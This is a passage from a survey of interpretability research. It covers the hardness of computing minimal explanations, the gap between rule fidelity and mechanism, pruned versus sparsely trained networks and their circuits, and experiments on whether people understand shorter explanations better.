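| Multilayer perceptron | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a single neuron, we can find the smallest set of input values that guarantees the output by ranking the values by how much they contribute and taking them from the top until they are sufficient. For a multilayer network, finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it probably remains hard even for a computer that can solve any NP problem instantly. The search has to find a set of values and also rule out every combination of the others that would change the output.

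The result for decision trees is surprising because people usually regard trees as easy to interpret. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that a minimal reason is easy to compute for a tree, so only a minimum reason is hard to compute.

Exact reasons are often too long to be useful, according to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023). A common remedy is to require only that the values make the output likely. In the loan example, a high income alone leads to approval for three of the four combinations of the other two inputs, so it is sufficient with probability 75%. But no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a minimal reason of this kind for trees, unless P = NP. One difficulty is that adding a value that counts against the outcome can now make a reason worse.

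Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, found very long minimal reasons in a model that only adds up weighted inputs. The model classifies scientific papers by the words in them and in papers up to two citation links away. On a dataset of 19,717 medical papers, the minimal reasons contained 629 word occurrences on average. The longest contained 45,288, so a reason can be minimal and still be too long for almost anyone to read.

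They then used these reasons to build a decision tree for the whole model. On another dataset, Cora, this gave 77 rules with a fidelity of 90.7%, while an earlier method gave 318 rules with 78.6%. This suggests that a better vocabulary can make a rule set both smaller and more faithful. But the rules refer to which words belong to the minimal reason for a prediction, so nobody can apply them to a paper without first running the model on it. The conditions may therefore already contain information about the prediction, which would make high fidelity easier to reach.

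### The same answers from a different computation

Even perfect fidelity on every input shows only that the rules and the network give the same answers. In the tomato network, n₂ simplifies to ReLU(red + medium + big − 1), which has the same value as n₁ for every tomato. The network computes this value twice, but its rules would be the same if it had only one of these neurons with its output doubled.

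A rule list can also be much more complicated than the computation it describes. A network can compute the parity of ten inputs with ten hidden neurons, where neuron k outputs 1 if at least k inputs are 1. Alternately adding and subtracting these outputs gives 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. It is hard to guess from a list of 512 rules that the network counts how many inputs are 1.

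In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) distinguish *external fidelity*, whether the extracted model and the original make the same predictions, from *internal fidelity*, whether they reach them in the same way. They describe internal fidelity as notably hard to assess. A common test ranks the inputs by their importance to each model and compares the rankings, but two models can rely on the same inputs and combine them differently.

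External fidelity is especially weak evidence when inputs are correlated. Suppose a lender's network uses income, and nearly all of its high-income applicants live in one district. A rule based on district would have high fidelity on the lender's records, but it would mispredict the network's output for a high-income applicant from elsewhere.

Gao, Huang and colleagues found that external and internal agreement can move in opposite directions. They kept their 16-word scorecards but replaced the classifier's internal states with predictions from a much smaller model that takes the text as input. When they trained this model only to predict the internal states, the scorecards' fidelity was 91.1%. When they also trained it to match the classifier's answers, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but its score for predicting the internal states fell from 0.686 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect. Both fidelities are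 higher than the 88.8% that the scorecards reached with the classifier's real internal states.

The scorecards still contain some information about what the classifier responds to. Gao, Huang and colleagues deleted the parts of a text linked to the scorecard's most influential word and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction. It did so an average of 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. But deleting text can change several internal states at once, so this test cannot show that the classifier uses that particular state or combines its evidence as the scorecard does.

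## Pruned networks and networks trained to be sparse

Rule extraction and circuit discovery leave a network as it is and look for a short description of it. Another option is to make the network itself smaller and hope that the remaining parts are easier to follow. Engineers have long done this by pruning, though for other reasons. Gao and colleagues instead trained networks that had few non-zero weights to begin with. Pruning and sparse training have given very different results.

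### What pruning optimises

The simplest method, *magnitude pruning*, removes the weights closest to zero, because these usually contribute little to a layer's output. Engineers then normally *finetune* the network, training the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, can lose 80% to 90% of its weights and remain about as accurate.

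In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin asked whether such a network had ever needed the weights that pruning removes. They used this procedure:

1. Give a network random starting weights, keep a copy of them, and train the network.
2. Remove some of the smallest weights.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
4. Train the smaller network, then repeat from step 2 to remove more.

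The *lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a dense network with random weights contains a sparse subnetwork that, when trained alone from the same initial weights, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. This resembles the first premise of the case for minimality, that a small part suffices, but the subnetwork suffices only as a starting point for training. Once trained, it is a new network that may not work the same way as the dense one.

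Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so newer methods prune it in one pass using a small sample of text. SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced in 2023, works layer by layer, adjusting the surviving weights to keep each layer's output on the sample as close as possible to the original. Wanda, from the same year, leaves the surviving weights unchanged. It gives the weight w from input x the score |w| × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ measures how large that input tends to be on the sample, and removes each neuron's lowest-scoring weights. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 10, and a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually around 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight, which changes the neuron's sum by about 1, whereas Wanda removes the 0.5 weight, which changes it by about 0.5.

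Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared Wanda and magnitude pruning by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Removing half the weights of Meta's small language model Llama 3.2 1B raised its perplexity from 17.7 to 53.1 with Wanda and to 2,583 with magnitude pruning. In their figures for Google's Gemma 3 1B, magnitude pruning did better than Wanda at lower levels of pruning, although they write that Wanda was consistently better. Removing 30% of Gemma's weights raised its perplexity from 64 to 822 with Wanda and to 333 with magnitude pruning.

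These methods are designed only for accuracy and efficiency, so none of their scores depends on whether a weight is part of something a person could describe. If pruning makes networks easier to interpret, that is a side effect.

### Units, saliency maps and concepts

Early studies looked for this side effect in single units. In 2019, Frankle and David Bau pruned ResNet-50 and checked which units responded to concepts that people had labelled in images. Most of the recognisable concepts survived heavy pruning, but the units did not become easier to interpret. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) cites a later study of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that found no significant relationship between interpretability and the share of weights removed.

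Suwal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about moderate pruning. They used the lottery ticket procedure on a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes. Removing 70% of the weights lowered its accuracy only from 84.2% to 84.0%. They then made *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that influenced a prediction. Pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, though most of this gain came from removing the first 10% to 20% of the weights. To test whether the marked pixels mattered, they removed pixels in order of supposed importance and measured how fast accuracy fell. Light pruning was enough to make accuracy fall faster with one type of map, but the other type required heavier pruning.

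Suwal and colleagues also extracted the main visual concepts the network used for the class "parachute". Before pruning, these were mostly bright canopies against blue sky. Once pruning reached 30%, the concepts increasingly mixed canopies with water or unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. So the network became harder to interpret by this standard while its accuracy stayed the same. The evidence is limited because they judged the concepts by eye and for only one class. They also compared the pruned networks with the original one, but not with an unpruned network that had gone through the same retraining.

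### A vision transformer with a finetuned control

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) included such a control. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, by 70% and 90%, mainly with Wanda. Zhang then finetuned the pruned networks, either on labelled images or by training them to imitate the original, and also finetuned an unpruned copy on labelled images.

Pruning did change the structure of the weights. Zhang treated each MLP block as a graph, divided it into groups of strongly connected units, and measured how much of the connection strength ran between groups. The *modularity gap* is how much higher this amount is in shuffled copies of the weights than in the real network, so a larger gap means more clearly separated groups. The gap doubled after 70% pruning and nearly quadrupled after 90%. When the shuffled copies kept the pruned positions empty, the gap at 70% fell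 from 0.54 to 0.33, so most of the increase came from the positions of the removed weights.

Zhang then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that reproduces the network's decision on whether an image belongs to the class, with every other node fixed at its average. The search resembled edge pruning, except that it chose among 74,160 nodes instead of edges. Three precautions made the circuits comparable:

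- The circuit had to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes. A circuit trained on the correct labels could follow rules that the network doesn't use.
- Zhang limited the effect of the normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. When most nodes are fixed, these layers amplify the others, so a few nodes can appear to do the work of many.
- Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they all agreed equally well with their own networks, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller.

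| | Original | Finetuned, not pruned | 70% pruned and finetuned | 90% pruned and finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | About 0.2 points above original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of surviving weights in the circuit | 22.8% | Not compared | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes shared by nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | Not compared | 0.184 | 0.197 |
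| How well single neurons identify a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

The circuits in the pruned networks were slightly larger than those in the original network and overlapped at least as much. They contained far fewer weights, about a third as many at 70% pruning and a ninth at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Even in the original, the average circuit had about 11,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read.

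The control matters most for the single neurons. Finetuning alone made them less specific to a class, and pruning recovered a little of that loss. Comparing only the original with the 70% pruned network would make the remaining loss look like an effect of pruning. In a second vision transformer, pruning made the neurons slightly less specific, so its effect on them is not consistent.

Pruned networks are fragile, which weakens the circuit comparison. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their averages, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned networks kept about half, and the 90% pruned networks kept almost none. Ablating nodes this way could therefore make the pruned networks' circuits look larger than they are. When Zhang used values from other images instead of averages, circuits were still larger after 70% pruning than in the original, but the difference at 90%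 disappeared. Pruning did not reliably give smaller circuits in any of the settings that Zhang considered fair.

Fragility also affects saliency tests, in which a faster loss of confidence as the most salient pixels are removed normally counts in favour of the maps. In Zhang's experiments, pruned networks lost confidence faster whether pixels were removed in order of salience or at random, and at 90% pruning the maps hardly did better than chance. Fragility could partly explain the gains that Suwal and colleagues report.

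To check that the circuits had captured something real, Zhang pruned the original network to 70% without finetuning, then restored only the removed weights inside one class's circuit. For American alligators, this raised accuracy from 48% back to its original 92%. Over all classes, it undid 93% of the damage from pruning with Wanda, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. It is therefore unlikely that the search found no simpler circuits because it was picking arbitrary sets of nodes.

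### Features in pruned language models

Borobia and colleagues studied whether pruning changes the features that sparse autoencoders find. They trained autoencoders on three language models before and after pruning. They counted a latent from the original model as surviving if it and a latent from the pruned model were each other's closest match and pointed in similar directions. After Wanda pruning removed 30% of the weights, 67% of latents survived in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in the larger Gemma 2 2B. Rarely active latents survived most often. In Gemma 3 after 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the least frequently active fifth of latents survived, compared with 15% of the most frequently active fifth.

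They suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share. But the autoencoders they compared before and after pruning seem to have had the same random starting point, which could also account for much of the survival. When they trained two autoencoders on the same model from different starting points, at most 4% of the latents matched. Rare latents receive few updates in training, so they would stay closest to their starting values whether or not the model was pruned.

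An autoencoder made for the unpruned Gemma 3 also reconstructed activations well after Wanda had removed half the weights, leaving 2.4% of their variation unexplained, compared with 1.1% before. But the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well even when the model can no longer predict text. Borobia and colleagues found that the latents that survived best affected the output no more than those that survived worst. Their study tests whether old descriptions still apply after pruning, but gives no reason to think pruned models are easier to describe.

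### Training with few weights

Gao and colleagues use the same rule as magnitude pruning, but they apply it throughout training:

1. Start with an ordinary dense transformer and train it to predict Python code.
2. After every update, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero.
3. Reduce the share of non-zero weights gradually over the first half of training until it reaches the target.
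4. At each point where a layer reads or writes information, also keep only the largest quarter of the activations.

A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough, so the network can still change which connections it has.

They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. They searched for nodes using the method Zhang later adopted, fixing the other nodes at their averages over the training data. They required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

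Circuits in a sparse model had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and so about the same general ability. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some of this difference comes from how they measure size. In a dense model nearly every possible edge exists, so a circuit has many more edges than one with the same nodes in a sparse model. Zhang counted nodes for this reason. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, also counted nodes when repeating the experiment with small models trained on children's stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage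 therefore seems real, but it is probably less than sixteenfold.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive at double marks and negative at single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit's neurons and attention channels together have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher could almost trace the circuit without knowing the task.

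Other circuits are less tidy. The circuit for counting nested brackets uses 6 channels with 283 outside edges, and Gao and colleagues left out further components that have another 1,217 outside edges.

Making a model of fixed size sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because there are more places to put the connections. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

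Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Graphics processors are fastest when multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think better software could help but that sparse models can never catch up. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train new models a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

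### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori also found that the circuits can misrepresent the model. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". Drori replaced the answers with nonsense, so that the circuit had to predict "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answers a probability of about 95%. The original task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size does differ between the two tasks, but finding a small circuit doesn't prove that the model can do the task.

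In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where "choose the gender of the first name" and "choose the opposite gender to the second name" give the same answer. The model was usually right even when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that followed that rule, and these were wrong on nearly every sentence with two names of the same gender.

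Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One node detected questions only after the search had removed most of the others. These results contradict the third premise for these circuits, even though the circuits were small and easy to read. Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have given more faithful ones. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. A commenter on the post recommends letting an adversary choose which other nodes to remove, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in parameter decomposition.

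### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem with a test that doesn't depend on finding circuits. They asked whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They took non-zero weights from MLP layers, set each to zero in turn, and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

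They scored a rule by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the rule applied and measuring how much of the lost performance came back. They also measured how much came back when they restored the weight only where the rule did not apply. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 100 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss by 90 units, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss by 5, the rule has a *recovery* of 0.90 and an *inverse* of 0.05. Its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.90. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. Without that limit, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

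They tested the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori with the same type of architecture, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
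| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The relative advantage of the sparse models grew as the test became stricter. The four models also ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, though the rates varied a lot. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed reliably. The dense models have hardly any weights with so large an effect, which is a sign that their computation is more distributed.

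Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may have a clear role that a rule about nearby words cannot express, such as responding anywhere inside an open string. Even when a weight passes, the rule doesn't fully explain it, because the rule predicts when the weight matters but not what it computes. For example, one neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others. These rules usefully describe the neuron's input, but they don't show how later layers use its output.

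### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Pruning and sparse training both produce networks with few weights, but a pruned network learned how to compute its outputs while it still had all its weights. Suppose a dense network stores the type of a quotation mark across 100 channels, and many neurons each read all 100. Removing 70% of the weights leaves each neuron reading about 30 channels. Different neurons keep different channels, so all 100 may still matter, in which case the circuit has no fewer nodes than before. If each neuron is instead limited to four input weights during training, it can't read much of a signal spread across 100 channels, so training favours storing the information in a few channels.

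Zhang proposes essentially this explanation as a hypothesis. The two studies also differ in other ways. Zhang studied image classification and removed at most 90% of the weights, while Gao and colleagues studied simple coding tasks and removed up to 99.9%. A direct test would be to train Zhang's vision transformer with sparse weights from the start and compare its circuits with those of the pruned version.

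Sparse structure can sometimes be obtained from a model that has already been trained. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a trained weight matrix with a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. When they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and finetuned the resulting model, it predicted text as well as a model they had trained to be sparse with the same number of non-zero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), using less than 1% as much training text. On two of the four tasks tested, the two models' circuits needed a similar number of edges. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the sparse-trained model did little or no harm, while removing those found in the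 decomposed model did hurt performance.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead continues training already trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, with a penalty on attention connections. The models kept their original loss with about 0.4% of these connections, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. So a sparsity constraint can work after initial training, provided that the method can reorganise the computation or describe it with new units. Ordinary pruning keeps the old units and mostly deletes connections between them.

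### Whether a sparse model explains a dense one

The AI systems people use are dense models, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable of them. They hope that both kinds learn similar mechanisms, so that researchers could study a collection of sparse models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, to learn what to look for in larger dense ones.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. The same tokens tend to be hard for both to predict. They also share a weakness, which the bracket-counting circuit revealed. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. With two open brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to 2/n, so it shrinks as the list gets longer. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that the full sparse model would close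 long nested lists with too few brackets, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

To connect the two kinds of model more directly, they train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a *bridge* before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through.

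In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and made the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon worked less well.

The main objection is that these are new models. *Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), illustrates how different sparse and dense versions of the same computation can look. They trained a small language model that allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. Descriptions of its neurons generated by a language model predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. When they trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed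 about 150 sparse ones. The sparse neurons help to explain this dense layer because it learned from them, but an ordinary dense model has no known sparse original.

In the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a member of the OpenAI team concedes that making new models is different from interpreting existing ones, but guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. A commenter doubts that people could ever fully understand a capable model, because it inherits so much detail from the world. The commenter adds that self-repair and components that suppress the right answer make even partial explanations unreliable.

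The bridge experiments don't yet answer the objection. Any model that closes strings correctly has to represent the type of quotation mark somehow, so changing that representation should change its output however it computes the rest. The evidence would be stronger if each intermediate step of the sparse circuit were translated into the dense model, and ablating or swapping it there had the effect predicted from the circuit.

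## Whether people understand smaller explanations better

The edge counts, rule counts and L0 values in the preceding sections are proxies for how well people understand an explanation. They are good proxies only if people understand smaller explanations better, which is the fourth premise. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) lists this as a common assumption among machine-learning researchers. Researchers also tend to extend it from models to explanations, so they consider a complex network understandable once it has a simple and roughly accurate explanation.

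"Understanding" can mean several things here, and experiments have measured at least four:

- predicting what a model will output for a new input
- noticing when the model is wrong
- finding an explanation plausible
- feeling that an explanation is complete, or that one understands it

### Predicting a model's output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York, and 998 of them had help from a model. The model was a linear formula that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only its output.

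The two formulas gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for each of the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference between the groups came from how the model looked. Participants guessed what price the model would give each apartment, saw the model's price, and then gave their own estimate.

| What participants saw | Average error in guessing the model's price | Average gap between their own estimate and the model's | Average error in their own estimate |
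|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

The first column of numbers is good evidence for the fourth premise. When people could see the formula, going from two features to eight doubled their error. People who saw the longer formula did worse than people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this last result only in a later, unplanned analysis, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

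The extra six features made no difference to the rounded prices of these apartments, and the formulas did not differ in how they treated bathrooms and floor area. Participants could therefore have ignored the six with almost no loss. Presumably they couldn't tell which terms to ignore, so the experiment supports leaving out irrelevant detail more clearly than leaving out parts that matter.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, summarise two studies that varied the size of rules and trees. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues found that people using larger models gave fewer correct answers, took longer and were less confident, though the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. In 2016, Piltaver and colleagues timed people on tasks such as classifying a case with a decision tree or explaining its classification, and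 found a clear relationship between the tree's complexity and how well people could use it.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. But a model can be easy to work through and still be too big to contemplate at once. A binary decision tree with ten tests on every path contains 1,023 tests, but a reader needs only ten of them to classify a case. Someone could use such a tree to predict the outcome of any loan application without knowing what sort of applicant it turns down. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently understandable, since a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

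Lipton also asks whether each part of a model has an intuitive meaning, and a smaller model can be worse in this respect. In one of Lipton's examples, a formula for flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on which other features it includes. Suppose that vaccination halves everyone's risk, from 20% to 10% for old people and from 4% to 2% for young people. There are as many old people as young, and 80% of the old but only 20% of the young have had the vaccine. Then 8.4% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 7.2% of unvaccinated people. A formula with vaccination as its only input would therefore give it a positive weight. Anyone can work out what this formula predicts, but many readers would take the weight to mean that the vaccine is harmful.

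### Two ways of being simple

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looks at models that almost everyone considers easy to understand and finds that they have surprisingly little in common. Räz considers only whether we can grasp the function a model computes, not its internal workings or its relation to the world.

We understand a linear formula through its form because each input contributes separately and changing an input has the same effect everywhere. Someone who has seen how the formula behaves at one point therefore knows how it behaves at every other. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one answer for each. We can't infer its answer in one region from its answer in another, so we have to start from the whole tree and work down. The only functions that both a linear formula and a tree can express exactly are constant ones, which are as easy to understand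 as a model can be but nearly useless because they give the same answer for every input.

A reader who easily understands one kind of model may be unable to follow another. The 11-input majority neuron, for instance, is easy to understand as a sum but not as a list of 462 if-then rules, so counting rules would overstate how hard it is to understand.

Räz also discusses MARS, a method that adds up straight-line pieces that are zero over part of an input's range. Its formulas therefore resemble both linear models and trees. To choose a formula of the right size, MARS penalises both the number of variables and the number of splits. Which model is simplest therefore depends on how these two kinds of simplicity are weighed against each other. No theory determines how many extra splits are as bad as one extra variable, so this has to be a practical choice.

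### Catching mistakes

People often want to understand a model so that they can tell when not to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom, so their prices for it were far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem more often. The same thing happened in the second experiment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula also made people's own estimates less accurate, and people who had no model made the most accurate estimates.

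This result concerns visible formulas in general, not short ones in particular, so it doesn't directly contradict the fourth premise. It does show that being able to predict a model is different from being able to criticise it, because the group with the short visible formula was by far the best at predicting the model but still not good at correcting it.

The effect also depends on the procedure. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which participants estimated each price themselves before they saw the model. In a fourth, the formula did no harm for participants who saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, though this explanation is less convincing for two coefficients than for eight. They also considered that people who had just predicted a high price might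 have stuck to it, but the fourth experiment had no prediction step, and the effect still appeared among participants who saw no message.

A short visible formula also didn't help people use the model when it was right. Participants' own estimates for ordinary apartments were worse than the model's, so they would have done better by following the model more closely. But the group with the short visible formula followed the model no more closely than the group with the long hidden one.

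A reader can also miss a mistake because the explanation leaves it out. Lal and Mithal's shortened rule lists, for example, reproduced only about half of the network's errors on two datasets. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite related work by Kulesza and colleagues on explanations of intelligent agents. Completeness mattered more than strict accuracy in helping people understand how an agent worked, although people lost trust if an explanation was too inaccurate. People who oversee a system therefore have reason to be careful about shortening explanations of it.

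### Which explanations people find convincing

In experiments that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, participants chose between explanations with different numbers of causes. For example, either one disease or a combination of two could explain a patient's two symptoms. Participants preferred the single disease when they had no other information. When they learned how common the diseases were, they still needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose the combination.

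This preference can lead people to choose the less probable explanation. Suppose one patient in 200 has the single disease, and one in ten has each of the other two, independently. One patient in 100 then has both, so the combination is twice as probable as the single disease.

However, people do not always prefer explanations with fewer causes. In 2017, Zemla and colleagues collected online explanations for everyday questions and found that readers preferred those with more causal mechanisms.

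Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that short rules might also fail to convince people. They ran five experiments with 390 participants, who made nearly 3,000 judgments. About a third of these judgments tested the effect of length. Participants saw a short and a long rule that applied to about the same number of cases, and said which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth surface above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

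In the table, a positive correlation means that participants tended to find longer rules more plausible:

| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility | Correlation after a test on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | Not reported |
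| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | Not reported |

The correlations for traffic and films are too small to distinguish from chance. So people did not favour short rules in any of the four domains, and in two they favoured long ones.

Part of the preference for long rules seems to come from misreading "and". "She invited friends and colleagues" usually means she invited both groups, not just the people who belong to both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it actually applies to fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a test that people could pass only if they understood "and" in its logical sense. The preference for longer rules about cities disappeared. For cities, 31% of people failed this test, compared with 11% for the original one, so the remaining participants may also have been more careful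 in other ways.

The preference for longer rules about mushrooms remained, but the evidence for it comes from only ten pairs. People who know little about mushrooms may also reasonably feel safer checking four signs than one before eating something.

In a well-known parallel from psychology, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been active in left-wing causes as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the second answer fit Linda's description better, and participants judged the answers by how well they fit.

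Another experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues suggests a further bad reason why people prefer long rules. They told participants how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. For example, "English-language films are rated as bad" was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and "English-language films released in 2010 are rated as bad" was right for 29 of 55 (53%). Participants found rules with a higher percentage more plausible but ignored the number of cases. Adding conditions often raises the percentage slightly but leaves far fewer cases, so people who ignore the number of cases will tend to prefer the longer rule even when its advantage is probably luck.

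Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. In a 2011 study cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of two kinds of data. The students found larger models easier to understand for labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller models easier for contact lenses, which they weren't expected to know about. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a method that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every attribute of the patient. An expert can fit extra details into what they already know, whereas a beginner has to remember each one separately.

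Short rules are also often written to distinguish things rather than describe them. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo. Someone who wants to know what elephants are like would rather hear that they are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. A circuit that is just sufficient to reproduce a behaviour is more like the trunk rule.

Plausibility is still a poor test of an explanation. Lipton warns that optimising explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones. The participants in these experiments could not check whether a rule was true, and a rule that convinces people may describe the network badly.

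### When an explanation seems complete

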